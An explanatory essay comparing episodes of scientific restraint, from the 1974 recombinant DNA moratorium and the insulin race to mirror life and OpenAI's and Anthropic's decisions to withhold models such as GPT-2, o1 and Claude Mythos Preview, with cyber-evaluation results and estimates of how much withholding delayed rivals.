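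Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, and on a weakened form of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in production. Publishing those results helped other researchers assess the designs, whereas publishing in December could have exposed people who had not yet been able to switch.

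The companies are using the time to replace their own vulnerable systems, and plan to finish the most critical ones before their 2027 deadline. British and American authorities had set the start of 2031 as the target for the general switch to quantum-resistant encryption, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). The newer standards already exist, so defenders know what to adopt. Anthropic and OpenAI have also tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

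Withholding the details has caused alarm. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes a week of increasingly dire speculation online, including predictions that banks would be exposed within days. Christopher Soghoian worries that panic could lead organisations to rush the switch and take down important systems. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. There is no public evidence that it did, but if it did, its silence left everyone else believing they had far more time to prepare.

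## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974

In the 1970s biologists around the world put off certain experiments by agreement, which nuclear physicists had failed to arrange in 1939. The moratorium began with one laboratory that held back on its own and lost its lead.

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined together from different sources, often different species. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for one protein. Many bacteria have plasmids, small rings of DNA that they copy separately from their main DNA. A biologist can cut open a plasmid with an enzyme, attach a gene from a frog or a person, close the ring and put it into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the foreign gene as it multiplies, so biologists call this cloning a gene. If the bacterium also uses the gene's instructions, it makes the protein. In 1969 Peter Lobban, a graduate student at Stanford University,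 proposed using cells in this way to mass-produce human hormones.

### Berg's laboratory holds back

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was studying SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells. In December 1970 a new graduate student, Janet Mertz, began work on putting SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan the following June on a training course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. An instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might cause cancer in people and urged Berg to stop.

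Pollack also drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* with a colleague, Joseph Sambrook. According to *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022), Pollack and Sambrook never sent it because they feared that the laboratory's director, James Watson, would retaliate.

Mertz gave up the project. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Berg saw no real danger at first but suspended the work that winter. By then his colleague David Jackson had joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid, making the first recombinant molecule from two unrelated species, but nobody in the laboratory put it into a cell.

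The suspension covered only that last step. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis discovered that the enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA so that the ends stick together again by themselves, which made joining two pieces of DNA much easier. Mertz used it to build molecules that could in theory multiply inside *E. coli*. When someone at a meeting in August asked whether she had tried this, she said she had sterilised them instead. But she and Davis published the method in November.

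That month Stanley Cohen, a geneticist who worked down the hall from Berg, discussed the method with Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), whose laboratory supplied EcoRI. By March 1973 they had joined genes from two bacterial plasmids and grown the result in *E. coli*. John Morrow, another of Berg's graduate students, then worked with them to clone frog DNA, which Morrow thought much less likely to raise safety concerns. Berg found out only after the experiment had succeeded, and was upset.

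If Mertz's molecules had worked straight away, Berg's laboratory could have cloned a gene in the summer of 1972, about nine months before Cohen and Boyer. So its restraint probably delayed gene cloning by less than a year. Withholding the EcoRI method as well might have delayed cloning for longer, since Cohen and Boyer used that method. Berg's aim was narrower: he wanted to keep tumour-virus genes out of gut bacteria. The restraint seems to have achieved that, since Cohen, Boyer and Morrow cloned other DNA, although Cohen and Boyer's plasmids raised a different worry because they carried genes for antibiotic resistance.

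The laboratory that had held back lost out. Cohen and Boyer became the legal inventors of the technique, and Mertz, who had nearly been the first to clone a gene, left the field.

### How the restraint spread

Berg organised a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses in January 1973, at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Some people there thought that caution could also lead to deaths. Francis Black of Yale argued that safety measures would delay progress against cancer, and that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives saved. Berg had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40, and found that all of them had been exposed, though none had fallen ill.

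In June Boyer announced the cloning result at another conference, although Cohen had wanted to keep it quiet until they published. Participants held an impromptu session on the risks and, according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, broadly agreed that the issue needed closer attention. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine, and the Academy asked Berg for advice.

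Berg's committee published an open letter on July 26, 1974, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until an international conference could assess them. One was giving bacteria antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have. The other was linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids. The committee asked only that biologists not undertake work with other animal DNA "lightly". The requested halt therefore covered only part of recombinant DNA research, though people often describe it as covering the whole field.

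About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They decided, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued the rules in the summer of 1976.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains how the containment rules worked. Each experiment had a physical containment level, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out). It also had a biological level, and riskier experiments required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

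The moratorium lasted seven months if it ended at the Asilomar conference, or nearly two years if it ended with the guidelines, as Stern (1995) counts it in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, say it was "universally observed". They organised the conference, so they are hardly neutral, but Yi's more critical history describes breaches only of the later rules, not of the moratorium.

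People still competed over ownership after the agreement. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer had signed the letter, Stanford applied for a patent on their technique. Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign away their claims as inventors. Berg knew about the patent and worried that publicity about it might derail the safety discussions. When Helling asked Cohen about the patent at Asilomar, Cohen refused to discuss it.

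### Why the moratorium held

Few people could do the experiments in 1974. Stern notes that only a small number of researchers had mastered the techniques even several years later. They knew one another, and many depended on enzymes from Boyer's laboratory, so breaking the agreement unnoticed would have been difficult.

They also shared a funder, the NIH, which paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support, as the National Library of Medicine points out. It probably did not need to threaten this often, because biologists were already used to following the advice of its committees.

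The 11 people who signed the letter asking for restraint, including Berg, Cohen, Boyer and Davis, were among those with the most to lose from it. Berg had already given up an experiment that might have made his laboratory the first to clone a gene. Unlike Leo Szilard's appeal in 1939, this one could not be dismissed as coming from outsiders or from people who had fallen behind.

Researchers who waited also knew they were waiting for the conference, which was only months away, and most other experiments were still allowed in the meantime. Methods for reading and synthesising DNA improved greatly during these years. Biologists also had a personal reason for caution, because the first person to catch something from a dangerous bacterium would probably be the one who had made it.

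A short pause works less well if nobody settles what happens afterwards. After two research groups made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air, 40 virologists announced a 60-day pause in early 2012. Pollack and Cobb write that the same problem soon returned because no overall authority decides whether such research is safe and needed. In 2014 scientists used bird flu sequences to build a new virulent virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic.

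The moratorium of 1974 may not have prevented any harm. After 20 years and millions of experiments, Berg and Singer knew of no documented hazard to public health from the technology, and they concluded that the scientists who had seen no risk were right. But they thought the effort was worthwhile because it helped biologists avoid restrictive laws and produced rules that officials could relax as evidence came in.

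Critics thought the discussion far too narrow. Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the research. The organisers considered inviting him but left him out.

### The race for human insulin

By 1976 commercial interest was growing quickly. People with diabetes relied on insulin from cattle and pigs. Bacteria that made human insulin would be worth a fortune, and three groups set out to engineer them: Walter Gilbert's at Harvard, William Rutter and Howard Goodman's at UCSF, and Genentech, a company that Boyer founded in April 1976 with the investor Robert Swanson.

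The two university groups worked with natural genes. They extracted the molecules that carry a gene's instructions inside the cell and copied them back into DNA. Genentech paid chemists at the City of Hope hospital, near Los Angeles, to build an insulin gene from its chemical components. The synthetic gene taught biologists less about how real genes work, but Genentech mainly needed the insulin.

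The choice of method also determined which rules applied. Natural human DNA might contain unknown virus genes, so the NIH guidelines required P4 containment for work with it, and almost the only laboratories that qualified were military ones built for biological warfare research. The guidelines did not cover synthetic genes, so Genentech could do its cloning in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco.

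Boyer had seen breaches of the rules derail projects and did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, according to Yi. Arthur Riggs, one of the City of Hope scientists, later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan."

The choice looked risky because Har Gobind Khorana's group had needed nine years and 24 researchers to make the synthetic gene it announced in 1976. But Keiichi Itakura, Riggs's colleague, cut the time needed to synthesize a gene from years to weeks, and in August 1977 the team made bacteria produce somatostatin, a human hormone simpler than insulin. That year, the president of Cetus, a rival company, still predicted that engineered insulin was at least five years away.

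Meanwhile, the UCSF group had broken the rules. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Goodman's laboratory, cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. It may have been an honest mistake. Stern writes that the work stopped when Rutter learned of it, while Yi says the scientists continued studying the clones for several weeks after discovering the breach. They destroyed the clones and published a version of the experiment that used a certified plasmid, without mentioning the first attempt. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time found that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

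Gilbert's group had trouble with the rules even though it obeyed them. The city of Cambridge, where Harvard is, suspended the riskier kinds of recombinant DNA work for several months from July 1976. By mid-1978 the group had got bacteria to make rat insulin and wanted to do the same with the human gene. Gilbert flew to England to try this, taking what he calls "a laboratory in a kit" (DNA Learning Center interview, *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*). The group had one month in a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment.

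The attempt failed because a speck of dried rat DNA had got into the human material before the trip. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry It Sort of Leaked* (1978) reported that the scientists spent much of their month working on what turned out to be rat insulin, which they had already cloned. Ullrich took his own human material to a laboratory in France, but contamination ruined that too. He later joined Genentech.

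Genentech's team produced human insulin in bacteria on August 24, 1978, and the company announced it on September 6. The drug maker Eli Lilly signed an agreement with Genentech and began selling the insulin in 1983.

The rules did not cause the contamination of Gilbert's samples, but they left him no time to start again, which he could easily have done at home. Stern thinks Gilbert might have succeeded at Porton Down at roughly the same time as Genentech. Even then, Harvard would have been further from a product, because Genentech had also worked out how to harvest pure insulin from the bacteria. So the restrictions may have kept Harvard from sharing in the victory. Patients probably lost very little time, because a second route was open and Genentech took it.

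### Mirror life

Biologists are now trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, a more ambitious goal than the moratorium's because nobody has built one yet. Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but all known life uses the right-handed form of DNA. In a mirror bacterium, DNA and the other molecules of this kind would be reversed. Antibodies and antibiotics might not work against it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might not recognise it. In the worst case, it could spread through people, crops and wild animals with little to stop it.

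The idea that mirror life could be dangerous goes back to a 1992 letter in *Science*, according to James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a group set up to discuss these risks (*Opening remarks*, 2025). *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that funders in the EU, the United States and China still supported projects to create it, some as recently as 2019.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. According to JCVI, an American genomics institute, several of them had once had a long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria. The group asked scientists to pause the work and funders to commit to not supporting it, the American immunologists' association reported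 (AAI, 2025).

Several American funders have since confirmed that they will not fund it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Researchers have held a series of meetings, including one in 2025 with more than 125 participants. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that the discussion there was about how governance might develop alongside the science, rather than whether anyone should ever do the work. Agreement on a permanent ban may therefore be weaker than the appeal suggests.

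Governments have started to act too. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that the ability to create mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of the necessary parts. In July the US government barred federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes biological agents more harmful, and a footnote in ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) extends the ban to mirror organisms. The ban does not apply to privately funded work. Stopping that work would take further legislation, according to CITI Program, which trains researchers in such rules.

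No group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism, but this is only weak evidence that the appeal has worked. Experts think building one would take another 10 to 30 years, so hardly anyone has had to give up something within reach. Restraint will be harder if the last steps become easy. Many biologists make mirror molecules, which last longer in the body and could be useful as drugs, and others are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Both kinds of research are valuable, and together they could provide most of what a mirror cell requires.

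### Money, speed and public funders

An AI developer could object, largely correctly, that biologists in 1974 had little money at stake, worked in a slower field and depended on a public agency. The moratorium began almost two years before Genentech was founded, and the company's first venture investment was $100,000. The AI start-up Inflection raised 15,000 times as much in nominal dollars.

The insulin race is a better comparison than the moratorium, because by then the biologists had investors and rivals. One group broke the rules, two took their work abroad, and the winner chose a method that the rules did not cover. The rules still had some force, since Gilbert flew to a germ warfare laboratory rather than ignore them. They also led Genentech, a private company, to change its plans, probably in part because its early work took place in Boyer's university laboratory.

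The difference in speed is a harder problem. AI models have typically kept first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about seven weeks, so a seven-month halt like the one before Asilomar could span four changes of leader. A company that stopped for that long while its rivals continued would risk much more than Berg's colleagues did, because their rivals had stopped too.

AI companies also have no equivalent of the NIH. They get most of their money from investors and customers, and no single funder could cut off a company that broke an agreement. The pressure would have to come from governments or from joint commitments among the companies, and each company would want a way to check that the others were keeping their promises.

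## OpenAI's withheld models and methods, from GPT-2 to o1

In February 2019 OpenAI held back a language model, GPT-2, without first asking its competitors to do the same. GPT-2 was a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a news story or an essay for several paragraphs, but even on familiar topics only about half of its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

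In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and abuse. For this reason, it withheld the full model, the training code and the data, and released only a paper and a much smaller version of the model. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure it was right, and admitted that some other researchers could reproduce the results. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

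### GPT-2's staged release

By May the experiment had become a "staged release". OpenAI would release a small version, watch how people used it, and then decide whether to release a larger one. It released versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

The plan could work only if everyone else who could build GPT-2 also withheld it, as Shevlane points out in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers. To a surprising extent, they did. Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model, Grover, and held back its large versions. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had released a full-size copy. By then Nvidia had trained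 a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, nearly released his own copy of the GPT-2 model that OpenAI had withheld. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) he estimates that he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it, and he had never worked with a transformer before. Computing would have been the main expense, but a Google programme for researchers lent him chips for free, and they were more powerful than the ones OpenAI had used. He said he would release the model on July 1 unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

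With OpenAI's help, Leahy then found that his copy was much worse than the original GPT-2. The usual measure is perplexity, and a score of 20 means that predicting the next word is about as uncertain as picking from 20 equally likely words. On a set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored about 19 and Leahy's copy about 44, according to his follow-up, *Addendum*. On another test, the scores were about 9 and 109. He kept the model private anyway, partly because someone might have used it as a shortcut to a better one.

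*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling adapted Grover's code, rebuilt the training data from links shared on Reddit and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It scored about as well as GPT-2 on most datasets. Google again supplied the computing, which the students valued at about $50,000. They released the weights in August 2019, arguing that many others could replicate GPT-2 and that large language models were the best tool for countering machine-written text. If they were right about countering such text, withholding GPT-2 had also kept a tool from the people trying to do so.

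The delay from withholding GPT-2 is unusually easy to estimate. OpenAI had released the model's predecessor, so it would presumably have released GPT-2 in February if it had not held back. The public got a close equivalent in August, about six months later, so the remaining months of the plan delayed very little. Other laboratories lost no time, because OpenAI had published the paper and they could start work the same day.

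### What OpenAI learned, and whether anyone prepared

OpenAI used the time to study the model with four outside research organisations. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI gave the small final increase as a reason to complete the release. By the same reasoning, the August release of the 774-million version was riskier, because it accounted for most of the increase in credibility.

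A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but concluded that this was not good enough to use on its own. If, for example, 10,000 of a million articles were machine-written and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the human-written ones, it would correctly flag 9,500 articles and wrongly flag 49,500.

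By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged it could not know of every threat. The staged release may have prevented misuse, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. The August release favours the second explanation, because from then on anybody could download a model almost as convincing as the full one.

A few research groups did prepare, and they learned that detection was harder than people might have hoped. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years, so nine months was not an absurd length. It also describes a staged release that collapsed in 2022. Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted computers before publishing the weights, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

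There is little sign that preparation went much beyond researchers. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time, later compared forecasting AI risks to trading on a financial market, where a person can be right about what will happen but wrong about when (Willison 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Training also became much cheaper. Willison (2026) reproduces an estimate that training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, and that a slightly better model can now be trained in three hours for about $73. Any safeguard that depended on keeping GPT-2 scarce would have stopped working long ago.

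### GPT-3 behind an interface

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. This time it kept the weights private and sold access through an interface. This served both safety and its business, because OpenAI could police its customers as well as charge them.

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier found that the first model better than GPT-3 was DeepMind's Gopher, which finished training in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Few people knew this because DeepMind did not publish its results until December 2021. Google, which had paid less attention to scaling up language models, took about 18 months to build a better model. Companies in South Korea, Israel and China also built models comparable to GPT-3, but none of them made the weights widely available.

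Meta was the first to do that. It set out to replicate GPT-3 and in May 2022, 23 months after the original paper, offered OPT-175B to researchers who applied for access. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the model as comparable to GPT-3. Cottier calculated that it was about 2% less accurate on average across 14 tests. BLOOM, which anyone could download, followed within a few months.

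The cost of computing held most organisations back. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each word or word fragment of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion fragments, so it needed about 3 × 10²³ operations. Cottier estimates that this final training run cost OpenAI $12 million, with a plausible range of $5 million to $33 million, and that experiments and failed attempts brought the total to about $49 million. The final run alone cost about 240 times as much as the Brown students' copy of GPT-2. Google would lend a student enough chips to train GPT-2, but nobody offered enough for GPT-3 on the same terms.

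The next obstacle was skill. A model of this size does not fit on one chip, so engineers have to divide it among many and keep them working together for weeks. Cottier thinks a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more. These obstacles slowed Leahy's later group, EleutherAI, which set out to replicate GPT-3. Even with free computing from a cloud company, it had reached only 20 billion parameters by February 2022.

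Neither obstacle explains why Google and DeepMind had not built such a model first, since they had the chips, the data and the engineers. According to Cottier, they were not convinced that a much larger language model would be so much more useful, or that the improvement was predictable enough to justify the expense. OpenAI convinced them by publishing research on "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, and then by announcing GPT-3.

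Public excitement about GPT-3 surged more when people used the interface and posted examples of what the model could do than when the paper appeared. The limited release kept the weights private but let thousands of people publicize the approach.

Replication also became cheaper over time. Meta's final run cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of OpenAI's, mainly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient. For large training runs, engineers could also use published tools that had not existed when OpenAI did the work. Meta added to these resources by releasing its code and a logbook of what had gone wrong.

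GPT-3's lag was therefore longer than GPT-2's for organisations without much money, but hardly longer for the richest ones. Several groups had copied GPT-2 within six months, and DeepMind needed only seven to beat GPT-3. GPT-3's cost did far more to keep it away from spammers than the staged release had done for GPT-2. But withholding the weights did almost nothing to stop other leading laboratories from following, because they did not need the weights.

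### o1's hidden reasoning and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024. Earlier chatbots usually began answering at once, but o1 first writes out a long chain of reasoning, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training adjusts its parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. It also published charts showing that o1's scores rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning.

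OpenAI did not publish o1's algorithm or training data, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. It listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the rest. This was closer to an ordinary trade secret than to the restraint OpenAI had tried with GPT-2, but both cases test how long a method stays exclusive when everybody knows it works.

It lasted about four months, until the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, with its weights, its full reasoning and a paper explaining the method. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems and OpenAI's December version of o1 solved 79.2%. o1 led Epoch AI's index until March, but R1 was close enough to alarm investors.

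DeepSeek's method is simple in outline. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program checks them. Each answer gets a reward r, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the procedure compares that with the rest of the group:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one answer out of four is right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets A ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one gets A ≈ −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the right answer more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely. If all four are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing, so the method needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally. DeepSeek had released such a model, V3, in December. It later said that the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $294,000. This lag was much shorter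 than GPT-3's partly because a company that already had a good model did not need another enormous training run.

### Whether DeepSeek copied o1

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, but it did not release the data outsiders would need to check this. People had also noticed that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. That is weak evidence, because by 2024 ChatGPT's text was so common on the web that any company collecting web pages would have collected some of it. DeepSeek has acknowledged that its web data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but denies having trained R1 on reasoning copied from them.

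Copying of this kind could have improved V3. It explains less well what was new in R1, since OpenAI had hidden the reasoning that a copier would have wanted most. DeepSeek had also published its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. It trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with rewards alone and no worked examples of reasoning, and the model's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71% during training. Because DeepSeek published the recipe, others could try it on small models, and several groups soon found that it worked.

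So DeepSeek probably developed the central method itself, with some indirect help from OpenAI outputs in the base model's training data. But R1 was not an independent rediscovery like that of public-key cryptography, because DeepSeek knew from September 2024 that long reasoning trained with reinforcement learning was worth a serious effort. DeepSeek had a preview of R1 online by November.

| OpenAI model | Announced | First comparable model elsewhere | First comparable model outsiders could download |
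|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Several unreleased copies by August 2019 (within 6 months) | Brown students' copy, August 2019 (6 months) |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Gopher, December 2020 (7 months) | OPT-175B, May 2022 (23 months, approved researchers only) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Preview of R1, November 2024 (10 weeks, on some mathematics tests) | R1, January 2025 (4 months) |

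Keeping o1's method secret delayed DeepSeek's R1 by at most four months, the lag between the two models. The delay would have been that long only if DeepSeek could have matched o1 on the day OpenAI published a full recipe. Keeping the whole model secret might have delayed R1 for longer, since DeepSeek would not have known there was anything to match.

### Whether OpenAI sped up its rivals

These episodes are part of a long-running argument about whether OpenAI was merely the first to build what everyone was already working toward, or whether its work led others to pursue the same technology.

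Some people think a laboratory that holds back loses its lead and changes little else. They can point to Google and DeepMind, which had the transformer, the chips and the staff. Language models were already getting larger every few months before GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, recalls that the Gopher team began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, well before the GPT-3 paper. DeepSeek's algorithm also predates o1.

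But Google had possessed nearly all of these ingredients for years without building a GPT-3. Irving himself says that GPT-3 added "an organizational push" at DeepMind. Another researcher, at an AI safety lab, guessed that it moved other labs in this direction about a year sooner. ChatGPT probably had a larger effect through the investment that followed it. OpenAI also trained some of its future competitors. Three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic.

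Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and the scaling laws, another developer would have found one or the other in about six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. This is an informed guess. Cottier consulted about 30 experts but says that many of the study's conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

Falling training costs make the longest delays hard to believe, although some critics of OpenAI think the true figure could be many years because an unfashionable idea can lie unused for a long time. The estimate that Willison reproduces implies that training a model like GPT-2 became about 2.5 times cheaper every year. At that rate, a training run that cost $12 million in 2020 would cost about $50,000 six years later, roughly what GPT-2 originally cost, since 2.5⁶ is about 244. Even if nobody had been willing to spend more than that on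 a language model, something like GPT-3 might therefore have existed by about 2026. The real delay would almost certainly have been shorter, because several companies were already willing to spend far more. One weakness of this calculation is that part of the fall in cost came from work people did because GPT-3 had excited them.

Most of the better evidence is in company files. The most useful would be DeepMind's and Google's budgets and computing plans from before and after May 2020. If DeepMind had already reserved the chips for Gopher in April, GPT-3 cannot have caused the project, though it may have sped it up. If DeepMind requested them in July, OpenAI's influence looks much larger. The public dates are consistent with either possibility. Gopher trained in November and December 2020, and Cottier estimates that OpenAI and Meta each needed only about three months for their projects, so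 DeepMind had time to start the project after reading the GPT-3 paper.

Outsiders can check whether GPT-3 was ahead of the trend in the size of training runs. A model that arrives on trend suggests that others were about to build it too. Cottier combined three estimates and concluded that GPT-3 came about 11 months early, but the individual estimates ranged from two months to two years, depending mainly on whether GPT-3 was compared with typical models or the largest ones. For o1, the equivalent evidence would be records of what DeepSeek was training in the summer of 2024 and OpenAI's logs of who had been collecting its models' answers.

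Public evidence suggests that OpenAI brought GPT-3-class models forward by months, perhaps a year. Its published results contributed most to this, and it never withheld results for long. It withheld model weights in 2019 and 2020 and a method in 2024, but each time it announced that the model or method worked. It came closest to full secrecy when it waited about four months to publish the GPT-3 paper, a delay that Cottier thinks did slow others down. A senior OpenAI employee gave the delay less weight, saying "it's months, it doesn't really count." DeepMind did not disclose Gopher until a full year after training it, so during that year no rival could copy the model or be encouraged by it.

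## Anthropic's withheld models, from Claude in 2022 to Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company said it did not want to speed up progress in AI and tried to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities. It released Claude in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

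Withholding Claude in 2022 could have delayed the first popular chatbot by about eight months at most, because ChatGPT arrived that November. As with Google's LaMDA, the public never tried the 2022 model, so nobody knows whether it would have been as popular as ChatGPT.

### The announcement of Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Within a few weeks, it had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system with a reputation for security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

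Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and its own competitor Google, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic predicted that others would soon have the capability, and wanted defenders to have a head start. It also had no secret method to protect. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the model's hacking ability came from the same general improvements that every other leading laboratory was pursuing. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that defenders had about six months before open-weight models became as good at finding bugs.

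| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected defenders | 0 |
| April 23 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public | 16 |
| April 30 | First British test results put GPT-5.5 level with Mythos Preview | 23 |
| May 13 | A newer version of Mythos Preview does better than GPT-5.5 | 36 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders | 63 |
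| June 12 | Anthropic suspends both models after a US government order | 66 |
| About September | Anthropic researchers judge an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, to have similar cyber abilities | About 150 |

### How close GPT-5.5 came

The British testing institute AISI tests models on hacking puzzles in which they must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On the hardest puzzles, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The difference was within the margin of error. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published earlier in April, reported 73% for Mythos Preview, which is 4.4 points above the later figure and a larger difference than the 2.8 points between the two models.

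AISI also simulates an attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. The network had no defenders, and setting off alarms had no consequences, so the results do not prove that either model could break into a well-protected company. But the models looked about equal, and as Willison (2026) pointed out, anyone could already use GPT-5.5. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic had not needed its extra caution.

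In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the simulation in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in three. The newer Mythos version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some of the earlier tests had used an early internal version, while Glasswing's partners had been using the stronger one since April 7. The first comparisons had therefore compared GPT-5.5 with a weaker model than the one Anthropic was withholding.

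With only ten attempts each, two equally good models with nine successes between them would split those successes at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. GPT-5.5 never completed the second simulation, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but combining many tests is a better way to compare the models.

Two analyses reached very different estimates of how far ahead of the recent trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were, meaning how much later models that good would have been expected. In early May, *How good is Mythos?*, by the blogger pointestimate, put Mythos Preview about three weeks ahead and GPT-5.5 about six weeks. In June, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview seven months ahead and GPT-5.5 two to three months.

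| Measure | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hardest puzzles, April | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| Simulated network attack, April | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
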